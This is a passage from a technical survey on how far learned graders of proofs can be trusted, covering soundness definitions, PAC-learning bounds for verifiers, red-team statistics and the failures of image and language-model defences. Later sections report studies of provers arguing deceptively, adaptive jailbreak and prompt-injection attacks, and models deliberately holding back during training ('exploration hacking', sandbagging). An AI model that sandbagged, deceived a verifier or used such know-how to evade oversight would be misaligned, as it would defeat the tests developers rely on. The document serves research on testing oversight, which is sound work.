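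The relaxed version of soundness is a number specific to one attacker and one acceptance threshold. Zhang and colleagues report two such numbers, the success rates of their two deceptive provers. Each rate comes from 198 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

A ranking by steps doesn't provide such a number and can conflict with it. Suppose grader A accepts no wrong solutions from an attacker for 6,000 steps, then accepts nearly all of them, while grader B accepts 5% of wrong solutions throughout. Under the main criterion for a successful attack, which compares average scores, grader A fails at step 6,000 and grader B never does, so B ranks higher. But if the deployed prover will train for only 5,000 steps, A is the better choice.

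The graders in the experiment also had no natural threshold for accepting a solution. They learned mainly to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem, and their scores could be any number. A developer who wanted to use one to accept or reject solutions would have to choose a threshold and measure the false acceptance rate separately.

The ranking is still useful for comparing training methods. It indicates that attacking a later grader in one of these ways will probably take more compute. The formal definition is much stronger, and a higher rank can't be used to calculate how close a grader comes to meeting it.

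### The worst claim instead of the average one

Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if two error rates add up to less than 1. The first is how often the verifier rejects a true claim, measured on the true claim it handles worst. The second is how often it accepts a false claim, measured with the worst possible claim and prover. The threshold can be this loose because repeating the protocol with fresh randomness can reduce the errors, as in Freivalds' check of matrix products.

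They identify two limits of Anil and colleagues' protocol, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions. The equilibrium theorem for that protocol requires zero soundness error, and any protocol with zero soundness error can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every true claim has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. Interactive proofs with a small soundness error can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

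The second limit is that, once the protocol allows soundness errors, a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity, as Hammond and Adam-Day prove. One reason is that the players' losses are averages over inputs. Suppose 99% of false claims are of a common type and 1% are of a rare type, and compare two rules that both accept all true claims. The first rejects every common false claim but accepts every rare one. The second accepts any false claim with probability 40%. The first has a lower average error on false claims (1% versus 40%) but a higher worst-case error (100% versus 40%).

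A verifier that minimises its average error picks the first rule, which wrongly accepts only 1% of false claims. But a prover that chooses a rare claim always succeeds, so the protocol is not valid. The second rule is valid, and 20 independent repetitions would reduce its error to about 1 in 90 million.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the averages with worst cases. In their game, the verifier tries to minimise the sum of its worst-case false rejection and false acceptance rates, while the prover tries to lower the first and raise the second. If a valid protocol exists, a prover and verifier form a valid protocol exactly when they are in an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The two can also exchange several messages, which removes the restriction to NP.

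Training on the worst case is difficult because nobody can try every claim. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average error on a large sample is enough if the problem is sufficiently regular, for example when the verifier's error changes only gradually between similar inputs. This seems unlikely to hold for computer programs. In their experiment, a median of seven edits turned a working program into a buggy one, and a verifier that is right about one version can easily be wrong about the other. They also show that a second adversary could search for the worst claims, but it would have to be able to produce any possible claim and choose the most damaging ones, which again assumes a best response.

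One study tested several protocols on 4,877 programming problems. For each problem, it took two solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one. GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The study's own protocol improved the verifier's test accuracy by around 11% compared with training the verifier alone. To get closer to the worst case, the study ran each test item ten times and measured the share of items the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this share, and a version with two provers that could not communicate did best.

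This count is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, because a single buggy program that always passes makes a protocol invalid. However, it covers only programs in the test set and provers trained alongside the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced training methods their theory suggests, and they caution against treating this line of research as a guarantee of safety yet.

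### Separating the answer from the argument

Kim and Lee address a different problem with Kirchner and colleagues' method. Provers that had to convince a small grader solved about 60% of test problems, compared with 80% for provers trained only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

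They also change both parts of the definition. Completeness no longer requires the prover to be right about every problem, only that the verifier accept its solution when it is. Soundness no longer mentions provers at all. For every problem *x* and every possible solution text *z*′,

*v*(*x*, *z*′) = 0 whenever *z*′ is wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues' definition reduces to this when *H* contains every mapping, because each wrong solution is then the output of some mapping in *H*. Their theorem already assumed such an *H*. Kim and Lee's version therefore makes the definition match the theorem, but the verifier now has to meet a standard that no red team could test in full.

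Kim and Lee ran a small experiment on 16,000 grade-school problems, using Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They gave a "sneaky" translator the right answers so that it could avoid them and argue for wrong ones. This translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. But they ran only two rounds and report no tests with people.

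The results for accuracy were clearer. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the combined system solved 56.9% of test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's own version of Kirchner and colleagues' method solved only 22.3%, but they acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair, because the prover in that version could not reason before writing its solution.

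The training reward also differs from the one in their theorem. In the theorem, a translator that keeps the solver's answer always gets a higher reward for a more convincing argument. In training, a more convincing argument raises the reward if the solver was right and lowers it if the solver was wrong. The training reward should make errors easier to catch, but only to the extent that the translator can tell when the solver is wrong.

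Splitting the prover into a solver and a translator could help a developer upgrade to a stronger model. The developer could replace the solver and keep the translator, so the red team would already have tested the model that writes the arguments. However, the translator works from the solver's text, so it might pass on a misleading argument from a stronger solver. The soundness claim would therefore have to cover the new solver and the old translator together.

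## Soundness on average and on every claim

Developers train and test a proof grader on examples, so they learn its error rate on similar examples, while soundness concerns the worst example. An intermediate guarantee holds for most problems but covers every proof a prover could offer for them. The three differ in who chooses the problem and who chooses the proof.

| Guarantee | Source of the problem | Source of the proof |
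|---|---|---|
| Average-case | A random draw from a fixed distribution | A random draw from the same distribution |
| Per-claim | A random draw from a fixed distribution | The prover |
| Adversary-chosen | The prover | The prover |

A verifier that learned from random problems usually has a per-claim guarantee for all but a small share of problems. A prover that can choose the problem will look for those exceptions, though it would gain nothing by choosing if the guarantee held for every problem.

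### Two graders with 99% accuracy

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common problems, and each has 50 possible faulty proofs. Half of the proofs in a test are correct and half are faulty, with every faulty proof equally likely. Two graders accept all the correct proofs. Grader A also accepts one faulty proof of each problem. Grader B accepts all 50 faulty proofs of 20 problems and none of the faulty proofs of the other 980.

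Each grader accepts 1,000 of the 50,000 faulty proofs, or 2%. Half of the test proofs are faulty, so each grader is wrong on 1% of the whole test. The table shows how each grader performs against a prover that exploits its weaknesses.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random problems and proofs | 99% | 99% |
| Prover's success on a random problem | 100% | 2% |
| Prover's success on a problem it chooses | 100% | 100% |

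Both graders have a soundness error of 1 when the prover chooses the problem. When the prover can't choose it, B is far safer than A, although the two have the same accuracy.

Averages can also hide real graders' errors on individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between an automatic grader and human markers, but these compare average marks for 14 AI models, so errors on single proofs can cancel out. The paper recommends that people still check the marks when the accuracy of an individual mark matters. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), another grader, marking out of seven, gave 10.8% of solutions over one point too many and 12.2% over one point too few. Its average mark could therefore be about right even though 23% of its marks were off by more than a point.

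### Probably approximately correct learning

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, describes how many examples it takes to learn a rule. The learner starts with a class *H* of candidate rules and a random sample of examples with the right answers. A rule is approximately correct if its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε. Because the sample might be unrepresentative, the learner is guaranteed to find such a rule only with probability at least 1 − δ, hence "probably".

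Suppose *H* contains 1,000 candidate graders, one of which is always right. The developer discards every candidate that gets a training example wrong and picks any of the rest. A candidate with an error rate above 1% has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting 991 random examples all right. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is therefore below 5%. In general, it is enough to have

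*m* = (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |*H*| is the number of candidates. The logarithm makes large classes affordable. A class of a million candidates needs about 1,680 examples, less than twice as many as a class of 1,000.

### What data a verifier needs

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to verifiers that check a proof one step at a time. Such a verifier judges each step given the earlier ones and accepts the proof if it approves every step. Otherwise, its first rejection marks where the proof goes wrong. Accepting a faulty proof counts as an error even if its conclusion is true.

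Their weakest kind, the simple verifier, learns from random proofs in which an expert has marked the first faulty step, if there is one. The formula above applies directly, so 991 marked proofs are enough for a class of 1,000 candidates. This guarantee holds only on average over the training distribution, and it can fail in ordinary use. An AI told that the verifier rejected step 4 can replace that step and resubmit the proof until it passes. The final proof then depends on the verifier's feedback and no longer comes from the training distribution.

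Training against a verifier has a similar effect. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from the weak verifier rose sharply, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the score kept rising until training ended.

A trustable verifier has a per-claim guarantee. For all but a fraction ε of problems from the training source, it accepts every correct proof on a reference list and rejects everything else. Training one requires random problems, each with a complete list of the proofs that should count as correct.

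The list lets the developer generate all the faulty examples needed. Suppose a problem's only correct proof has steps *a*, *b* and *c*. The faulty examples are every first step other than *a*, every continuation of *a* other than *b*, and every continuation of *a*, *b* other than *c*. Every faulty proof departs from the correct one, and its first departure is one of these examples, so a candidate that rejects them all rejects every faulty proof of that problem. The PAC calculation then works as before, with whole problems in place of single proofs, and 991 problems are enough.

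In this way, a verifier can handle proofs unlike any in its training data, provided the problems still come from the same source. That condition matters, as Grader B shows, because a prover that can choose the problem needs only one exception to get a wrong proof accepted.

The method suits problems with few acceptable proofs. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a solver that always follows the same branching rule, so each problem has one reference derivation. In informal mathematics, even rewording a step produces a different proof, and a trustable verifier rejects valid proofs that are missing from the list of acceptable ones. There are also too many faulty examples to generate, since a step of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible versions.

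When there are few possible steps and only one correct proof, anyone can use the verifier to find the proof by trying each possible step until the verifier approves one. With 100 possible steps and a proof of 20 steps, this takes at most 2,000 queries. Such a verifier is effectively a prover, so a scheme in which the verifier is supposed to be weaker is unlikely to produce one. Balcan and colleagues show that a verifier can avoid giving away the proof in this way if it only has to reject complete faulty proofs and may approve a wrong step along the way. For example, it can quickly check a proposed solution to a set of logical conditions, even though finding the solution is believed to be hard.

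### Never accepting a faulty proof

Often a problem has too many correct proofs to list, and the developer has only one, chosen at random, and no faulty proofs. In that case, Balcan and colleagues keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the proofs in the sample, and accept a new proof only if every remaining candidate accepts it. The correct verifier is always among them, so no faulty proof can pass, even if the prover chose the problem. The method therefore has an adversary-chosen guarantee with a soundness error of 0.

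The rule is sound even with no examples, but it may then reject almost everything. It may need many examples to accept correct proofs. For 1,000 candidates, the bound is about 696,000 examples to accept at least 90% of correct proofs on 99% of problems, with 95% confidence. This bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates, |*H*|, rather than its logarithm. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no method can avoid this growth if it must reject all faulty proofs and accept at least half of the correct ones.

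| Training data | Proofs the guarantee covers | Enough examples for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random proofs with the first faulty step marked | New proofs from the same source | 991 proofs |
| Random problems with all their correct proofs | Every proof, for 99% of problems from the same source | 991 problems |
| Random problems with one correct proof each | Every faulty proof of every problem | About 696,000 proofs |

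Some classes are much easier to learn. Suppose there are ten possible axioms and the 1,024 candidates differ only in which of them they permit. Each correct proof shows that the axioms it uses are permitted, and the learner accepts only proofs whose axioms it has already seen in correct ones. The number of examples needed then grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates. This works because, for any two candidates, the class also contains one that accepts exactly the proofs they both accept.

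### Counting mistakes against an adversary

All of these results use random training data. In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), an adversary instead chooses a sequence of problems and proofs, adapting each one to the verifier's earlier verdicts. For each proof, the verifier names the first faulty step or reports that there is none, and an expert then reveals the right answer. Approving a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a valid one is a completeness mistake. The question is how many mistakes the adversary can force in total, however long the sequence.

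A verifier that may make both kinds of mistake can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each time it is wrong, at least half of those candidates were also wrong, and it discards the ones that were. If it starts with 1,000 candidates, at most 500 remain after one mistake, 250 after two, and 1 after nine. The last one is the correct verifier, so the adversary can force at most nine mistakes. In general, for a set *H* of candidates, the limit is log₂ |*H*|.

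A verifier that must never approve a faulty step can approve a step only when every remaining candidate accepts it. Suppose each of the 1,000 candidates rejects one proof, a different one for each candidate, and accepts all others. The adversary presents valid proofs one at a time, choosing each so that one remaining candidate rejects it, and the verifier must then reject it too. The expert then reveals that the proof was valid, which eliminates only that candidate. The adversary can make the verifier reject 999 valid proofs this way, which matches the general upper limit of |*H*| − 1.

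If the verifier may make just one soundness mistake, the same class becomes easy. It accepts everything until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the correct candidate. *Verify to Amplify* also gives a bound for every finite class. If the verifier may make *k* soundness mistakes, the total is at most the largest *m* for which

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + ... + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *m*. For 1,000 candidates, this gives 999 mistakes when *k* = 0, 44 when *k* = 1, 18 when *k* = 2 and 12 when *k* = 3.

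Whether perfect soundness is worth the rejections depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the class in which each candidate rejects one proof, perfect soundness is worthwhile only if one wrong acceptance does more harm than 999 wrong rejections. For some puzzles, perfect soundness adds no mistakes. If the candidates differ only in which of ten moves they permit, a verifier that approves only moves it knows to be valid makes at most ten mistakes, all of them wrong rejections. By contrast, in an infinite class based on ten-dimensional geometry, the adversary can force unlimited mistakes on a verifier allowed only eight soundness mistakes, but at most nine mistakes in total on a verifier allowed nine soundness mistakes.

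The limit of nine mistakes for 1,000 candidates applies to a verifier that keeps learning from an expert. The soundness game requires a fixed verifier. If a developer freezes the verifier after five mistakes, it may still accept some faulty proof, in which case its soundness error is 1.

The paper converts mistake counts into a guarantee for a frozen verifier, but only for problems from a fixed distribution and for the provers used in training. The conversion also requires training on proofs that those provers write in response to the learner's own verdicts. Training instead on transcripts of provers working with a perfect verifier can lead to a higher rate of soundness errors for the same amount of data, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class. *Verify to Amplify* shows this by constructing a prover that starts proposing a particular faulty step when the verifier wrongly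 rejects a valid one. That faulty step hardly ever appears in the transcripts, because a perfect verifier never rejects a valid step.

### Is there a correct grader in the class?

Both papers' main results assume that some candidate in *H* gives the right verdict on every step. Without this assumption, the unanimous rule no longer protects against flawed proofs. If all 1,000 candidates accept the same false lemma, they will unanimously accept a proof that uses it.

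For puzzles, the premise is true if the developer has listed all the possible rules. For a neural grader of informal proofs, it depends on how the class is defined. The class could be every possible setting of a network's weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and the PAC formula then calls for about 1.1 trillion marked proofs to reach a 1% error rate. Real networks learn from far fewer, so the formula doesn't explain their accuracy. It would also be impossible to run the unanimous rule over so many settings, and nobody knows whether any of them would grade every informal proof correctly.

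The other option is to choose from a shortlist. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a finite collection of language models, which makes the sample sizes manageable. The premise is then that one of the models on the list is perfect.

Tests of actual models contradict this premise, which allows no errors at all. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 model configurations judge 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems that experts had already checked. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 26.7% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 3.6% of the valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of the invalid ones. All 11 accepted at least 26% of the invalid proofs. The proofs were deliberately chosen to be hard to judge, so these rates are probably higher than on typical proofs, and newer models may do better.

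The models did worse still when they had to reject a proof for the right reason, as a step-by-step verifier must. GPT-5.5's success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts'. Kong and colleagues also trained an automatic grader that accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. This resembles the unanimous rule, but the theorem's protection depends on including a correct verifier, which adding imperfect passes doesn't provide.

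Imperfect graders may also share blind spots. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* sometimes treated a fatal gap as a minor missing justification, and sometimes accepted an elaborate argument whose central claim was unproved. It made the most errors on solutions written by o3, the model it was built on. If all the graders on a shortlist are built on the same model, they could well all accept such a flawed proof.

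The premise also requires a single right verdict for each proof. In the study of olympiad grading by Ospanov and colleagues, two experts gave the same mark out of seven to only 58% of solutions, though their marks were within one point on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for competitions where experts only pass or fail a proof. Even rare labelling errors would be a problem for a method that rejects a candidate grader after one disagreement with a label. If 1% of labels were wrong, 991 examples would contain about ten wrong labels, and any one of them would eliminate a perfect grader.

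Balcan and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds even when no candidate verifier is correct on every problem. Given enough data, including the complete list of correct proofs for each training problem, the learned verifier does almost as well as the best candidate. If the best candidate mishandles 30% of problems, for instance by accepting at least one faulty proof of each, the learned verifier might mishandle 31%. A prover that could choose the problem might then get a faulty proof accepted every time. *Verify to Amplify* leaves noisy labels and classes without a correct verifier as open questions.

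## What follows when a red team fails

Without a guarantee from learning theory, developers of proof graders rely mostly on red teams. When a red team fails to fool a grader, the usual argument for trusting the grader has four premises:

1. The red-team prover rarely got a false claim accepted.
2. It was close to a best response, so no prover with the same resources would have done much better.
3. The deployed prover is no stronger.
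4. The verifier, the prover's access to it and the source of the claims are the same in use as in the test.

The conclusion that the verifier will rarely accept a false claim in use follows if all four premises are true, but the test measures only how often the red team succeeded. Modest errors in the other premises multiply. Suppose the red team succeeded 1% of the time, a best response would succeed three times as often, and false claims are twice as likely to be accepted in use as in the test. The false acceptance rate in use could then be 6%.

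### What 300 failures show

Suppose a red-team prover makes 300 independent attempts and the grader rejects them all. If the prover's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that this prover's success rate is below about 1%.

If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts. A bound of 2⁻¹²⁸, which cryptographers get from a reduction and a hardness assumption, would require about 10³⁹.

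The attempts have to be independent. If the prover makes ten attempts at each of 30 problems, and all ten at a problem succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent results and the bound rises to 9.5%. The problems should also be new to the grader. A developer who retrains the grader on the solutions that fooled it, then repeats the test on the same problems, may only be measuring how well the grader has memorized them.

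Testing more provers adds only limited assurance. Suppose 20 different red-team provers each fail in all 300 attempts. Each prover's bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 20 may well be wrong. To cover all 20 at once with 95% confidence, the bound on each prover's success rate has to be about 2%. That bound still doesn't cover a new prover that attacks in a different way, and further attempts by the same 20 wouldn't change that.

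### Two deceptive strategies against one verifier

The red team sometimes succeeded in the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, which used the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The prover knew the right answer to each question but was told to defend a wrong one, while the verifier, unaware of the deception, questioned it for up to 12 rounds. A "naive" prover picked a plausible wrong answer and argued for it. A "strategic" prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence.

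The verifier accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers from the naive prover (exact 95% confidence interval 3.2% to 10.3%) and 18 of 198 from the strategic one (5.5% to 14.0%). Zhang and colleagues found that the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). Four runs ended because the prover's replies were in an unreadable format. These count as rejections, but leaving them out hardly changes the rates.

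The paper's theorem needs a limit, *q*, on how often a single check passes a false claim, and this limit must hold whatever the prover says and however the conversation has gone so far. Zhang and colleagues state that their two success rates do not estimate *q*, because the rates cover only two strategies. The rates also describe whole conversations, not single checks. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had warned in *Trust but Verify*, an earlier paper on the same protocol, that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to ordinary language models with fixed weights.

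Another result in the paper suggests that neither deceptive prover was close to a best response. When the same prover tried to answer the same 198 questions correctly, it first gave a wrong answer to 47 of them, and the verifier accepted 7 of those without revision (14.9%, 95% interval 6% to 28%). The interval is wide, and the 47 questions were probably harder to check, since the stronger model had got them wrong. Still, the instruction to deceive did not clearly produce more false acceptances than honest error did. A better red team could have started from the mistakes the model made when trying to answer correctly.

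### Why a red team can fall short of a best response

A prover trained by reinforcement learning can improve only on what it happens to try. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of solutions that contain a small arithmetic slip, and 60% of solutions that rest on one particular misreading of the problem but contain no calculation errors. Partial versions of the misreading score worse than an arithmetic slip, so small adjustments to the prover lead away from it. If the prover writes the full version once in a million solutions, a training run of 100,000 solutions has only about a 10% chance of including it. If it never appears, the success rate levels off at 5%, just as it would if no prover could do better.

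Such a resting point is a local optimum. A training run can also end too early (the attacks by Kirchner and colleagues stopped at 8,000 steps) or use settings that don't suit the grader.

Research on image classifiers has the longest record of attacks that fell short. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, usually supported by experiments in which attacks failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which their designers claimed would withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on disrupting the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which small changes will help. The adversarial examples still existed,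 and attacks that got around the disruption defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the defences, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

After that, researchers proposing new defences knew that they should adapt their attacks to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences whose creators had tried to do this, and defeated them all. No single strategy would have worked against every one. So people who knew about the earlier failures and sincerely tried to find a best response still fell well short.

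The same history provides the best reply. One of the nine defences in the 2018 study was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for it. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, roughly what its authors had said. Later attackers did not overturn those claims either. When many independent teams with strong reasons to break a system keep getting similar numbers, it becomes reasonable to believe that the attacks are near their limit.

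Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is stuck, and these also apply to a grader's red team. An attacker with more access should not do worse than one with less. If an untrained prover that writes many solutions fools the grader more often than one trained on the same number of scores, something is wrong with the training. Making the attack easier should also raise its success rate. If a tester lowers the score the grader requires for acceptance until almost any solution should pass, and the red team still fails, the original failure was uninformative.

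### Red teams in 2025 and 2026

Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. They mostly address jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences whose original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences of a small model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

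There are reasons to expect more such surprises with text than with images. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks on text. People still found better attacks than automated methods did. So when an automated red team fails to fool a grader of written proofs, that is weaker evidence of robustness than when a similar attack fails on an image classifier.

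Automated attackers are improving, however. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which is no longer quite true. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack published image defences without human help. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those with real research code. *Claudini* reports that AI agents invented attack algorithms that succeeded up to 80% of the time against a safety model, while existing methods with the same computing budget stayed below 50%. A red team that came close to the best anyone could do with its budget at the time may therefore fall far short of what the same budget achieves a year later.

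Robustness testing is more settled for image classifiers. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works in experiments, though it becomes impractical for large models and protects only against the kind of attack used in training. The choice of attack now matters less than it did. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one classifier's accuracy was 48.4% under a standard attack and 42.4% under a stronger one, and for most of the others the gap was between two and five percentage points. Researchers also check the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a public ranking of attack programs, set up because a faulty program can make a weak network look robust. Nothing comparable exists for a grader that a company built for its own use.

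### Models that hold back

Starting the red team from the deployed prover's weights is also risky, because the model may perform below its ability. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model never writes a convincing wrong solution, all the scores are equally low and training has nothing to reinforce.

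Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that behave this way by training them to avoid high-scoring answers on selected tasks. They then tried to recover the missing ability with reinforcement learning, but the models resisted, while performing normally on related tasks. They point out that this could undermine safety arguments based on debate, in which reinforcement learning is supposed to make one model find the flaws in another's answers.

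The experiment shows that such resistance is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary models resist. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. But Jang and colleagues conclude that these models lack the tendency to act on such plans more than the ability to form them. Monitors easily detected the models that the researchers had built to resist, either from their reasoning or from their actions alone, and a little training on ordinary examples quickly restored the hidden ability.

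A study by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners gives both sides more support. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team had to say which. The second team classified only one of the five correctly when it could study the models but not train them, and two when it could. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. A tester who cannot detect the problem can therefore sometimes remove it anyway. (Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial models may be easier to restore than ones that hold back for reasons of their own.)

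This remedy is harder to apply to a soundness test. A correct demonstration for an ordinary exam question is the right answer, but for a red-team prover it is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. The red team is running the test because it doesn't have such a solution. Demonstrations from other tasks may not be enough, since Taylor and colleagues found that training models on tasks where they were not holding back did not restore their performance on tasks where they were holding back.

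### Planting flaws to test the red team

A developer can test a red team by giving it verifiers with known flaws. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They replaced the last layer of a defended network with one that was certain to misclassify some slightly altered version of each test image, then ran the attack from the defence's original paper. If an attack misses these known flaws, its failure to find flaws in the unmodified network gives no reason to think that there are none.

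The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks also broke the other two. Running the test before publication would have alerted the authors to a problem, even if nobody had yet invented the successful attack.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, hid flaws much more carefully. They wanted to test programs that try to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the right answer for every input in some range. Such a program may contain bugs, and if it declares a network safe when no attack can find an error, there is normally no way to tell whether the program is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to be wrong at particular inputs but right wherever an attack was likely to look.

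They planted ten errors in each of 26 small networks. They checked that each network was wrong at the chosen inputs, then attacked it with far more effort than usual, including a search with 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded an error if any attack succeeded near it, which left 206. Each network also came with ten test cases without planted errors, so that developers could not pass by declaring everything unsafe.

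The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification programs. For one type of network, two of the programs "proved" that there were no errors in cases where Zhou and colleagues had planted them. Both relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that two settings of the network were always equal. The developers have since fixed it. The 206 errors are also direct evidence about red teams, because a strong attack failed to find any of them.

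A developer could adapt the method to a maths grader by making 20 copies of the grader and training each to accept a different kind of faulty proof, such as one that divides by a quantity that could be zero. The developer would mix these with unaltered copies and give them all to the red team without saying which were which. If the red team found 18 of the 20 flaws within its budget, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%.

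Sensitivity determines how much the red team's failure should reassure the developer. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that the real grader had a 50% chance of containing a flaw of this sort. If the red team finds 90% of such flaws, its failure lowers the chance to about 9%. If it finds only 30% of them, the chance is still about 41%.

Testing the red team on planted flaws is the best available defence of the premise that it was close to a best response, because the test measures its ability instead of relying on a general impression of effort. Planted flaws also provide demonstrations for training, which a red team otherwise lacks. If the prover does not exploit a flaw even after training on an example of it, its failures elsewhere are only weak evidence that the oversight is sound.

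The measurement, though, covers only flaws like the planted ones. Flaws that are easy to plant may also be easy to find, and a developer who wants a good result could choose them for that reason. Zimmermann and colleagues guard against this by reporting how often a purely random search finds the planted errors, and a grader's developer could do the same. *SoundnessBench* used networks with no more than 75 input numbers. A flaw in how a language model reads a long proof is very different, and it is unclear how anyone would plant one that resembles flaws nobody has thought of.

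### What can change between the test and use

The developer can best support the premise that the deployed prover is no stronger than the red team by deliberately making the red team stronger. The developer can start the red team from the deployed prover's weights and give it more training, more queries and more information about the grader than the deployed prover will have. The developer then has to avoid upgrading the deployed prover or training it further. If outsiders can submit solutions, the relevant prover is the strongest one that any of them can build.

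The verifier can change as well. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so a developer who rents a grader may have tested a version that is no longer running. Keeping the weights, instructions and acceptance threshold fixed solves this, but the developer then has to repeat the test after each improvement.

The number of attempts a prover gets is easy to overlook. The stress test by Zhang and colleagues used one run per question, but Sedoc and colleagues also describe a version of the protocol that gives the prover up to six attempts, with a summary of its earlier failures before each new one. If the strategic prover had a 9.1% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in six. Real attempts at the same question are probably not independent, which would lower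 the figure, while the summaries might raise it.

The verifier in the same paper did much worse on harder questions. With honest provers, it accepted 14.9% of wrong first answers on GPQA Diamond. With the same pair of models, it accepted 32.1% (134 of 417) on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark of expert knowledge. It accepted right first answers there less often than wrong ones, at 25%, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood. A test on questions easier than the real ones is therefore likely to underestimate how often the verifier accepts wrong answers.

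A developer can defend this premise by drawing the test claims from the same stream as the real ones and continuing to audit after deployment. If experts check 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors, then probably fewer than about 1% of the answers accepted in that period were wrong. This audit doesn't depend on how good the red team was, but it needs experts who can judge the answers, and it happens after the verifier has accepted them.

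### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

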